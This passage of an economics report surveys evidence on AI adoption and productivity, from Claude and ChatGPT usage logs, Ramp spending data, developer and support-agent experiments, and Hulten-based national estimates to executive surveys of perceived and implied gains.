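Claude's users are more technical. In February 2026, tasks from computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 35 percent of conversations on Claude.ai. The ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of all conversations, down from 24 percent three months earlier.

Much of that fall had causes other than AI spreading through more of the economy's work. Programmers were moving from Claude.ai to tools that run through the API, and personal conversations rose from 35 to 42 percent of the total as more casual users arrived. In the API, the share of the top ten tasks rose instead, from 28 percent in August 2025 to 33 percent in February.

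Anthropic reports that in about 49 percent of jobs, at least a quarter of the tasks have appeared in its data on Claude use. This shows the range of tasks people have tried, but not how many workers in those jobs use Claude for them.

Logs show how much of a task people hand over, which gives them a clear advantage over surveys. Anthropic classifies a conversation as automation if the user gives an instruction and leaves Claude to carry it out, perhaps with a few corrections, and as augmentation if the user works on the task with Claude, checks something or tries to learn. Augmentation made up 53 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Businesses that use the API delegate far more. In a 2025 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic put automation at 77 percent of their use.

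By February the API figure had fallen sharply, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, splits a job into many small requests, and the index labels each one as a separate task. So a change in the software can alter the figures even if people delegate just as much as before.

The June edition adds a score from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decides on its own. Claude Code sessions score 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in Anthropic's chat and office products. About two-thirds of that gap comes from people delegating more of the work on the same kind of task. For example, a blog post typically takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth in the chat and office products but a single prompt in Claude Code.

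### What businesses pay for

Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, tracks its customers' spending on AI. It counts a business as an adopter if the business pays for any AI product during the month (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). By that measure, 56.8 percent of its customers were adopters in October 2026 (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

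Ramp's figure is more than twice the Census Bureau's latest rate, although both count every firm equally. Ramp's customers are probably keener on new software than the average American business. On the other hand, the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that payment records miss free tools and AI built into other software. Payment records also can't show whether anyone uses what the firm has bought.

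Payment data show how unevenly firms spend on AI. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October. Firms in the top 10 percent spent $801, and those in the top 1 percent spent a median of $10,200, a rate of more than $120,000 a year. That top 1 percent provides 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from businesses in the data. Most of these firms are technology, finance and technical services companies with venture capital funding. Some probably buy AI to run products they sell, so their spending is weak evidence of how their own staff work.

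Spending is also concentrated within firms. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer support's share rose from 0.8 percent in June to 13.3 percent in October.

Renewals would be better evidence of value than first purchases, because a firm that renews has had time to judge the product. Few renewal figures have been published, however. LPL Research's *AI Adoption Rates Will Likely Rise From Here*, which draws on Ramp data from November 2025, mentions higher retention but gives no rate. The fourfold growth among OpenAI's existing customers makes mass cancellation by heavy users unlikely, but many light users could still have cancelled.

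Payment records can also show what firms stop buying. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, followed businesses that had hired freelancers through online marketplaces before ChatGPT. The marketplaces' share of spending fell from 0.66 percent in late 2021 to 0.14 percent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. Among firms that had relied most on freelancers, each dollar cut from marketplace spending came with 3 cents of extra spending on AI, compared with 30 cents among firms that had relied on them somewhat less.

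Stevens concludes that AI replaced freelancers at a small fraction of the cost, but the 3-cent figure is probably too low. Stevens identified the firms that relied most on freelancers by their spending in a single quarter, and unusually high spending tends to fall back whether or not AI replaces anyone. The calculation also leaves out the time employees spend doing the work with AI.

Links between AI spending and growth are even harder to interpret. In Ramp's *Spring 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026), the top quarter of AI spenders more than doubled their revenue between November 2022 and December 2025, while firms that spent nothing on AI grew by 15 percent. *Does AI eliminate jobs?* (Kharazian, 2026) finds that firms that adopt AI increase employment by 10 percent. But a fast-growing company has more money for AI and more staff to use it, so the spending could be a result of the growth.

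### Why logs and surveys disagree

Bick and colleagues compared their worker survey with usage logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and found little agreement on which tasks people use AI for. The correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, even when both were logs. Use also looked much more concentrated in the logs, where the ten most common tasks accounted for 46 to 61 percent of it, compared with 22 percent in the survey.

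Much of the disagreement seems to come from classification. The occupational database usually defines a task by both its activity and its purpose. A lawyer polishing a contract is drafting a legal document, and a scientist polishing a paper is writing up research. The classifier usually has no information about users' jobs, so it tends to put both conversations under "Edit written materials or documents". More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations ended up in that category, although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that list the task.

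Even a perfect classifier would leave a second problem, because a task's share of conversations combines several quantities:

share of chats = (task's share of all work × adoption rate for the task × chats needed each time) ÷ total chats

Suppose report writing is 10 percent of all work, people use AI for 20 percent of it, and each report takes one chat. Debugging is 2 percent of all work, people use AI for half of it, and each bug takes four chats. AI then helps with twice as much report writing as debugging (2 percent of all work compared with 1 percent), but debugging produces twice as many chats.

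The survey covers only ten tasks per occupation, so it misses AI use for minor ones. The providers' data also differ. In the data that Bick and colleagues used, OpenAI classified single messages, while Anthropic classified whole conversations. Anthropic's own figure for the top ten tasks is 19 percent, much lower than the 46 percent from Bick and colleagues. This is partly because Anthropic counts narrowly defined tasks, while Bick and colleagues grouped them into broader activities.

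Researchers have used chat shares to estimate which occupations AI affects most. Bick and colleagues think those estimates are likely inaccurate, because they count conversations by lawyers, scientists and others who edit as conversations by editors.

Logs are more reliable about what the text itself shows. Writing, for example, is the most common basic activity in both an earlier round of the survey and the ChatGPT logs. The June edition of Anthropic's index records what each conversation produced, which avoids guessing the user's job. The most common outputs were explanations (17 percent), documents and reports (15 percent) and guidance (11 percent).

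### Which signs would point to a transformation

Four trends in these records could suggest that AI is transforming the economy: more tokens used, more users, deeper use within firms, and whole processes handed over to AI. All four could increase without any gain in output, but some are stronger evidence than others.

Token counts are the weakest sign. Kharazian reports that in October, Ramp customers' spending on tokens rose by 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic, while the average price of a token fell by 21 percent. If that fall applied equally to both companies, their customers bought 27 to 29 percent more tokens for almost the same money. Some of the extra tokens may have gone to useful work, and others to longer answers, failed attempts or uses that were worthwhile only because they cost so little.

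Anthropic argues that token use tracks the value of work. Conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those from the worst-paid third. But this comparison uses the usual pay for a job rather than the value of what Claude produced, and there are large exceptions to the pattern. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about one-twentieth as many tokens.

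The number of users says more about how far AI has spread, but a weekly user may have sent only one message.

Deeper use within the same firms is a better sign, because people who already know the product are finding more to do with it. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool. But extra use can shift work to other people without reducing it. If AI helps one employee write a report twice as long, colleagues have to spend more time reading it.

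Handing over a whole process is the most informative of the four because it comes closest to the reorganisation that let electric motors raise productivity. It can also raise productivity without raising output, if the firm produces the same amount in fewer hours of work. The gain disappears if checking and correcting the results takes up the hours saved.

There is little sign of autonomous AI agents in most businesses' token use. Stevens (2026) reasons in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that agents working around the clock would spread AI use more evenly over the week. If use were perfectly even, Sunday would account for 14.3 percent of it. Sunday's share of business token use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions.

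This is good evidence against large numbers of agents running day and night without supervision, but weaker evidence against automation in general. An AI system that processes invoices or answers customers is busiest when they arrive, which for many businesses is on weekdays. The growth in customer support spending could reflect this kind of automation, which the Sunday test would not detect.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. People still limited how much the agents could achieve. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, so staff built tools to monitor the agents instead.

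Unlike most log studies, this one also measures output. Anthropic produced more code per person, closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts, and individual employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools. But more code may not mean more valuable software, and sales per salesperson would also have risen if customers wanted more of Anthropic's products.

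## From time saved on tasks to national productivity

Usage records show what people do with AI, but not how long the same work would have taken without it. Experiments can measure that by giving AI to some workers, or for some tasks, and comparing them with the rest. Many find large gains. Estimating the effect on a whole economy takes a further calculation, and economists using the same formula have reached answers that differ by a factor of ten.

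### What the experiments found

The best-known study covers 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. The company introduced an AI assistant gradually, so Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. Those with the assistant resolved 14 to 15 percent more problems per hour, according to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas's running review of the research. Less experienced agents gained 30 to 35 percent, while highly skilled agents gained very little and the quality of their work sometimes fell slightly.

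Kevin Zheyuan Cui, Mert Demirer and colleagues analysed three randomised trials with almost 5,000 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The developers used an early version of GitHub Copilot, which completed code as they typed. It raised the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) they finished by about 26 percent. Less experienced developers again gained more. However, the success rate of attempts to build a working program fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra activity may have been trial and error.

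Experienced workers sometimes gain more from AI than beginners do. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* reports that generative AI had raised programmers' productivity by 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, and that the whole gain came from experienced programmers. Less experienced programmers used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for experienced ones, but hardly benefited.

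Some of these studies measure output per hour and others measure time per task, so their percentages can't be compared directly. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, ChatGPT cut the time professionals took to complete writing tasks by about 40 percent. Someone who needs 40 percent less time can produce 67 percent more per hour (1 ÷ 0.6). The support agents' 15 percent gain in output per hour means only 13 percent less time per problem.

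METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The study recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

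The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists had predicted a 39 percent cut and machine-learning experts 38 percent. The trial was small and covered unusually large, demanding projects that the programmers already knew well, so we can infer little from it about programmers in general. But it does show that people can be badly wrong about how much time AI saves them.

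METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. This time AI seemed to help. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the original group 18 percent less time with AI and the newcomers 4 percent less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks on which AI was not allowed. Some also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which made their time hard to record. This kind of experiment becomes harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

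### From code to software that people use

Speeding up a task increases output only if the rest of the production process can keep up. Software is a good place to check this because programmers leave a record of each stage.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Current non-adopters would have been a less reliable comparison because many of them may use AI privately.

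The study covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that carry out a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
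| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions ready for users) | 1.3 times |

With AI, programmers' commits almost tripled but releases rose by just 30 percent, so commits alone overstate the gain in output. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and this human effort is 0.25, which means that one is a poor substitute for the other. If the two were equally important at some stage of the work, doubling the code alone would raise that stage's output by 21 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent.

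Some of the shrinkage may come from how output is measured. Lines of code were never a good measure of value, and AI often writes more of them than a person would. A release can also contain more improvements than it used to. But app store data suggest that counting releases does not hide a large gain. Demirer and colleagues found that new apps have become more common since mid-2025 in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study does not cover software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

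*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for AI tools without limits on use, so He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

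The company reached its target in the tenth month. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI caused only part of this increase. He and colleagues estimated a gain of 46 percent when they compared developers with their own earlier records and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month. Two methods that compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted give average effects of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

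There is little sign that people gamed the target, for example by splitting one change into several. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose at least as fast as the total number of pull requests. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Code review came under strain because the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39 to 21 percent. AI reviewers took over much of the work, and the share they reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not have to undo changes more often than before, but the study did not measure what the extra code was worth to customers.

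Producing the extra code also raised the company's spending on Claude Code from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The national accounts treat this spending as an intermediate input, so the company's value added rises only if the new features earn more than it spends on the AI.

### Hulten's theorem

To turn savings on tasks into an effect on the whole economy, most economists start from a result that Charles Hulten published in 1978. It says that when some part of an economy becomes cheaper to run, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by that part's share of GDP multiplied by the saving:

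TFP gain ≈ share of GDP affected × average cost saving

Suppose a task accounts for $10 of every $100 of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 20 percent. The economy can now produce everything it did before for $98, which leaves $2 of labour and equipment free to produce something else. TFP therefore rises by about 2 percent.

The theorem is appealing because it can be applied without knowing how industries depend on one another. In an efficient economy, an extra hour of labour is worth about the same wherever it is used, so it doesn't matter where the freed workers go. The theorem does assume that they do other useful work. It is also exact only for small changes, because a large saving can change the task's share of the economy.

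### One formula, two answers

The most influential use of the theorem is by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, splits each side of the formula into two parts. The share of GDP affected is the share of tasks that AI could help with, multiplied by the fraction of those for which using it would be profitable. The cost saving is the saving on labour, multiplied by labour's share of the cost:

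0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.0066

That is a TFP gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.068

Aghion and Bunel's result is 6.8 percent over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. The table is based on a comparison in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*. The table's last column shows what Acemoglu's ten-year figure would be if he adopted only that row's input from Aghion and Bunel.

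| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's result with this input changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labour cost saved on each task | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of the cost | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

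Most of the disagreement is about how much work AI can help with and how much of that will be worth doing with AI, rather than about AI's effect on individual tasks, which the experiments measure. These three inputs are multiplied together, so moderate differences in each lead to a very large difference in the result.

Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study of whether language models could greatly reduce the time each task takes, while Aghion and Bunel's 60 percent comes from a study based on the abilities that jobs require. The first study fits the formula better, because the formula uses the share of tasks that AI can make cheaper. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the second study does not give a share of GDP, and assume that the GDP share would be similar.

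Aghion and Bunel's figure for profitability is more convincing than Acemoglu's. His 23 percent is the estimated share of computer-vision tasks, such as inspecting products with a camera, that American firms could profitably automate at the costs of the time. Using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI gets no cheaper. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, about as fast as the price of computing power on graphics chips has fallen recently, which raises the share to about 50 percent after ten years. If costs halved every year, it would be about 80 percent. But his figure and theirs are both based on computer vision, which is a poor guide to what language models cost.

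The two estimates also use different experiments. Acemoglu averaged the results for support agents and professional writers. Aghion and Bunel added a trial in which programmers finished a coding exercise 56 percent faster with AI. Acemoglu had left that trial out because he considered the exercise too narrow. The software studies support his decision, since gains on a narrow coding task shrink a great deal before they reach users.

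When Aghion and Bunel combined the lowest plausible values for every input, and then the highest, they got a range from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of that range. The three scenarios by Korinek and colleagues span a wider range. The MIT Stone Center calculates that they imply TFP gains of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points a year up to 2030.

More detailed models give results within the same range. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) estimates gains for 65 American industries separately and finds that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. Jonathan Haskel and Carol Corrado extrapolate from the growth of investment in software, data and other intangible assets instead of counting tasks. Their central estimate for labour productivity, according to a talk announcement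 from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute, is up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

### The same calculation from hours of use

Forecasts need a guess about how far AI will spread. To estimate its effect so far, researchers can replace that guess with data on use:

productivity gain ≈ share of work hours assisted by AI × share of time saved in those hours

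Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, asked American workers how much time AI saved them. In November 2024, users reported saving 5.4 percent of their hours, or about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including nonusers, the saving was 1.4 percent. Using wage data and a standard model of the economy, they estimated that this saving would raise productivity by 1.1 percent. With surveys from early 2025, the saving rose to 1.6 percent of all hours and the possible productivity gain to 1.3 percent, according to Quality Digest.

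The time saved per hour of AI use seems to fall as use increases. According to the St. Louis Fed, workers in information services used AI for 14 percent of their hours and saved 2.6 percent of their hours, or about 11 minutes per hour of use. Workers in leisure, accommodation and other services used it for 2.3 percent of their hours and saved 0.6 percent, or about 16 minutes per hour of use. Multiplying today's average saving per hour of use by a much larger number of hours could therefore overestimate future savings.

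The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (February 2026) estimates the productivity gain over one year rather than the total gain. The share of work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. Multiplying that 1.6-point increase by typical task-level gains of 15 to 30 percent gives 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth.

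Anthropic's estimate is much larger, at 1.8 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year for ten years. TIME reports that this corresponds to 1.1 points of TFP growth. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) bases the estimate on 100,000 conversations, for which Claude judged how long each task would have taken a person with and without its help. By Claude's estimates, the average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI, and its help cut that time by about 80 percent. The paper then weights the savings by how much time each occupation spends on such tasks and by that occupation's share of total pay, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says AI Could Nearly Double US Productivity Growth* explains.

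An 80 percent saving means producing five times as much per hour, far more than any of the experiments found. The saving is Claude's estimate of its own usefulness, based on transcripts of tasks that people had chosen to bring to it. The transcripts don't show the checking and correcting done afterwards. Anthropic says its estimate of productivity growth is not a prediction. *ChatGPT, Claude and Productivity*, a blog post by the AI vendor Gend, reports that Anthropic later lowered that estimate to about 1 percentage point a year to allow for tasks that Claude fails to complete.

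| Calculation | Time saved | Result | What happens to the time freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bick and colleagues | 1.4% of all hours, as workers report it | Productivity 1.1% higher in total | Workers use it to produce more |
| The Economist | 15–30% of an extra 1.6% of hours | 0.25–0.5 points of growth over a year | Workers use all of it productively, which The Economist considers too generous |
| Anthropic | About 80% on each task, by Claude's estimate | 1.8 points a year for ten years | All of it becomes higher output per hour as AI spreads |

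The effect of saved time on national productivity depends on what workers do with it. If they produce more, output rises. If their employer cuts their paid hours instead, output stays the same but output per hour rises. If they take a longer break at work, neither output nor output per hour changes, so national statistics show no gain.

Bank of Korea economists Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 for *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026). Recent users said AI had cut their working time by 3.8 percent, which came to 1.4 percent across all workers, the same as in the American survey. Suh and Oh also asked users to rate their current output against a pre-AI level of 100. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, practically zero. They conclude that workers mostly took the saved time as leisure on the job.

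That conclusion is plausible but goes a little beyond the data. Workers can only guess at both quantities, and errors in their guesses push the correlation towards zero. A correlation also can't show whether output rose on average, only whether it rose more for those who saved more time. Still, the survey is a good reason to treat time savings as an upper limit on the gain in output.

These estimates also test Acemoglu's forecast. His TFP gain of 0.7 percent corresponds to about 1.2 percent more output per hour over the decade, once firms have added capital to match. The 1.3 percent that Bick and colleagues estimated for early 2025 already exceeds that. Either his forecast was much too low, or much of the time workers said they had saved never became output. The survey alone can't show which, because METR's programmers also reported saving time but were actually slower.

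### Bottlenecks

Even time that workers use well may add little if other parts of production hold them back. This argument matters most for forecasts of very fast growth. Suppose production needs all its tasks in fixed proportions and AI makes some of them free. The most that output can then rise depends on the share of costs that remains:

| Share of costs that AI removes | Largest possible rise in output |
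|---|---|
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |
| 95% | 1,900% |

However good AI becomes at the first 20 percent of work it takes over, the resulting productivity gain never exceeds a quarter. Explosive growth would require AI to take over nearly all work, and quickly.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, use this kind of reasoning against forecasts of 10 percent growth or more. They are not sceptical about the technology, and think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. They also accept that standard growth models allow double-digit growth if machines can replace workers throughout the economy. But they list five conditions that would all have to hold:

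- Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself advances explosively.

The second condition is the least obvious. When a product becomes very cheap, people often spend a smaller part of their income on it and more on things that are still expensive, such as personal care or housing in a popular city. The economy then depends increasingly on the activities that have improved least, which economists call the Baumol effect. For example, enormous gains in productivity left farming with a small share of American jobs.

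Moll and Imas consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years, though they don't offer it as a forecast. Growth of 4.7 percent a year would double the economy in 15 years. Their argument is therefore compatible with AI being far more important than Acemoglu's estimate suggests.

Bottlenecks can also disappear suddenly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps. A data scientist, for example, defines a question, finds data, analyses them, drafts a report and presents it. If AI does only the analysis, a person has to check it, but if AI finds the data, analyses them and drafts the report without interruption, a person has to check only the report. Adding a step to the chain requires no extra checking but adds another chance of failure.

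As a hypothetical example, suppose each of the three middle steps takes an hour by hand, AI does them instantly, and each check takes a person 20 minutes. If the work fails a check, AI redoes it and the person checks again. When AI gets each step right half the time, checking the steps separately takes 120 minutes on average, and checking only the final report takes 160, because all three steps are right only one time in eight. When AI gets each step right 90 percent of the time, checking the steps separately takes 67 minutes on average, and checking only the final report takes 27. Checking only the final report is faster once AI's success rate on each step passes about 58 percent.

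In this model, AI can improve for some time and bring only modest gains, until a different way of organising the work becomes cheaper. The study also finds some evidence of chains in practice. The steps people give to Claude tend to be next to one another, and people use AI less in jobs where the suitable steps are scattered. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the study relied on an AI model's guesses about the order of the steps in each occupation.

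### What the formula leaves out

Critics of Acemoglu's estimate object more to his formula than to the numbers he puts into it. The formula counts only savings on work that people already do, so it misses new products, faster research and further improvement in AI itself.

New products are hard to predict, and their early record is mixed. App stores gained many new apps that few people used. Books did somewhat better. Imas reports that Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 while average quality fell. Yet they estimate readers could eventually benefit 25 to 50 percent more than before, because the larger selection includes more good books. Much of that benefit would not appear in GDP, which counts what readers pay, not how much they enjoy a book.

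Faster research may be the largest omission. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that AI could double productivity growth just by letting more fields of research use computing power, and that Acemoglu sets this possibility aside in a single sentence. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their figure, so they describe it as a possible lower bound. They argue that a better way of finding ideas, unlike cheaper production, could raise growth permanently.

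But research has bottlenecks too. An AI system can propose millions of new materials, but labs still have to make and test them. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, physical tasks like these are why even the extreme scenario speeds up the growth of ideas only slightly. So it's fair to say that Acemoglu's estimate is too low because it omits research, but nobody has a reliable figure to replace it.

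A formula with a single, fixed saving per task leaves out later improvements in the machines, and this omission is easier to quantify. Jones and Tonetti note that a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the difference has been at least 3 percentage points a year across American industries. At that rate, a task that was only just worth automating would cost about 26 percent less after ten years than if a person still did it, and 45 percent less after twenty.

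Better AI tools also seem to be easing the bottlenecks in software development. In the GitHub study, autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent, while all three generations of tools together raised them by 30 percent. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI now does much of the reviewing that would otherwise have delayed the extra code. If AI catches mistakes as well as human reviewers did, it will have eased one of the main limits on output. If it doesn't, the company will have to make more repairs later, and those repairs would be counted as additional output when output is measured by merged pull requests.

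## What has happened inside firms that adopted AI

If AI saves workers time, their employers should eventually sell more with the same staff or the same amount with fewer people. So far, few executives say either has happened. Company filings and Danish employment records also show little effect, though a study of European firms finds a gain of about 4 percent. Firms that adopt AI were often doing better than others beforehand, and all such comparisons have to account for that.

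### What executives report

In their four-country survey, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives how AI had affected sales volume per employee at their firms over the past three years. The five possible answers ranged from a fall of more than 5 percent to a rise of more than 5 percent. The researchers counted large changes as 7.5 percent, small ones as 2.5 percent and "no impact" as zero, which gave an average gain of 0.29 percent over the three years. More than 90 percent of executives reported no effect on the number of employees.

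The 89 percent who saw no effect on productivity include executives at firms that don't use AI. If every firm that reported an effect uses AI, then about 16 percent of firms using AI noticed one (the 11 percent that reported an effect divided by the 69 percent that use AI).

Some executives may have missed small gains, because sales per employee change for many reasons and an extra half a percent due to AI would probably be hard to notice. If every firm that answered "no impact" had gained 0.5 percent, the average gain over three years would be about 0.7 percent instead of 0.3, which is still small.

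The same executives expect larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predict that AI will raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent, though 60 percent of firms expect no effect. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.3 percent, British executives 1.9 percent, and German and Australian executives 0.9 percent. Even the American forecast comes to about 0.75 percentage points a year, below the 1 to 1.5 points that earlier general-purpose technologies added.

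Yotzov and colleagues defend these forecasts by showing that executives have predicted their own sales fairly well. Firms that expected faster growth did grow faster, but a forecast 10 points higher typically meant growth only about 5 points higher. Predicting how much of a firm's growth AI will cause is harder than predicting the growth itself. American workers in a parallel survey expected AI to raise productivity by only 0.9 percent. They expected it to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent, while American executives expected it to cut employment by 1.2 percent.

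### Perceived gains and actual sales

Baslandze and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 finance executives at American firms around the end of 2025 and measured productivity in two ways. They asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated the gain that those answers implied:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

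Suppose an executive says that AI raised output per worker by 3 percent, raised revenue by 1 percent and left staffing unchanged. The gain implied by revenue and staffing is 1 percent, so the other 2 points of the perceived gain have not shown up in either.

| Gain in labour productivity due to AI | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived by executives | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Implied by their answers on revenue and staffing | 0.6% | 1.8% |

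The implied gain for 2025 averaged about 0.8 percent in finance and 0.4 percent in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services such as retail and hospitality. These averages include firms that spent nothing on AI. Among firms that invested in it, the implied gain ranged from 0.8 to 1.5 percent, depending on the sector. For at least three-quarters of the firms in the sample, the implied gain was zero or negative.

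Baslandze and colleagues think the perceived gains are larger mainly because revenue takes time to catch up and does not yet reflect improvements in quality. They point out that in each sector, the gain executives perceived in 2025 is about the same as the implied gain they expect for 2026, which would fit a one-year lag in sales.

That match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives. The two measures also differ by 1.2 percentage points in both years. A one-year delay would produce this pattern if gains kept growing, but the pattern would also appear if executives overstated the gain by the same amount every year.

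We have good reason to suspect that executives overstate AI's effect on productivity somewhat. The programmers in METR's study believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, and executives are further from the work than programmers. They may also want to justify money already spent. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, although its effect is not clear in aggregate data.

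Firms don't seem to be producing much more and passing the gain to customers through lower prices, which would leave revenue almost unchanged. Yotzov and colleagues asked about the volume of sales, which should not fall when prices do, and found an even smaller effect.

Executives may also be counting spare capacity as a productivity gain. If AI lets an accounting firm prepare 5 percent more tax returns but no new clients arrive, its finance chief could reasonably say that staff have become more productive. The firm would not benefit financially until it found more clients or reduced its staff.

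Baslandze and colleagues asked executives to choose from ranges and converted each answer to the midpoint of its range. This conversion does not explain the gap, which remained when they used the top or bottom of each range instead.

The next round of answers should help show whether the main cause is delay or overstatement. If it is delay, the implied gain for 2026 should be close to 1.8 percent. If the implied gain stays near 0.6 percent while perceived gains keep rising, overstatement is the better explanation. For now, the implied figure is the safer estimate, though it also depends on executives' guesses about how much revenue AI brought in.

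Capital deepening accounts for only about 15 percent of the implied productivity gain from AI, whereas it explained almost half of the acceleration in American labour productivity during the computer boom of the late 1990s. *AI, productivity, and work*, a later summary by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, explains that most firms rent AI instead of buying equipment. Subscriptions, services and training make up 65 percent of AI spending at smaller firms and 54 percent at those with more than 500 employees. Gains were largest at firms that had invested in AI to improve their products or reach customers rather than to cut costs.

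### Why adopters look better than other firms

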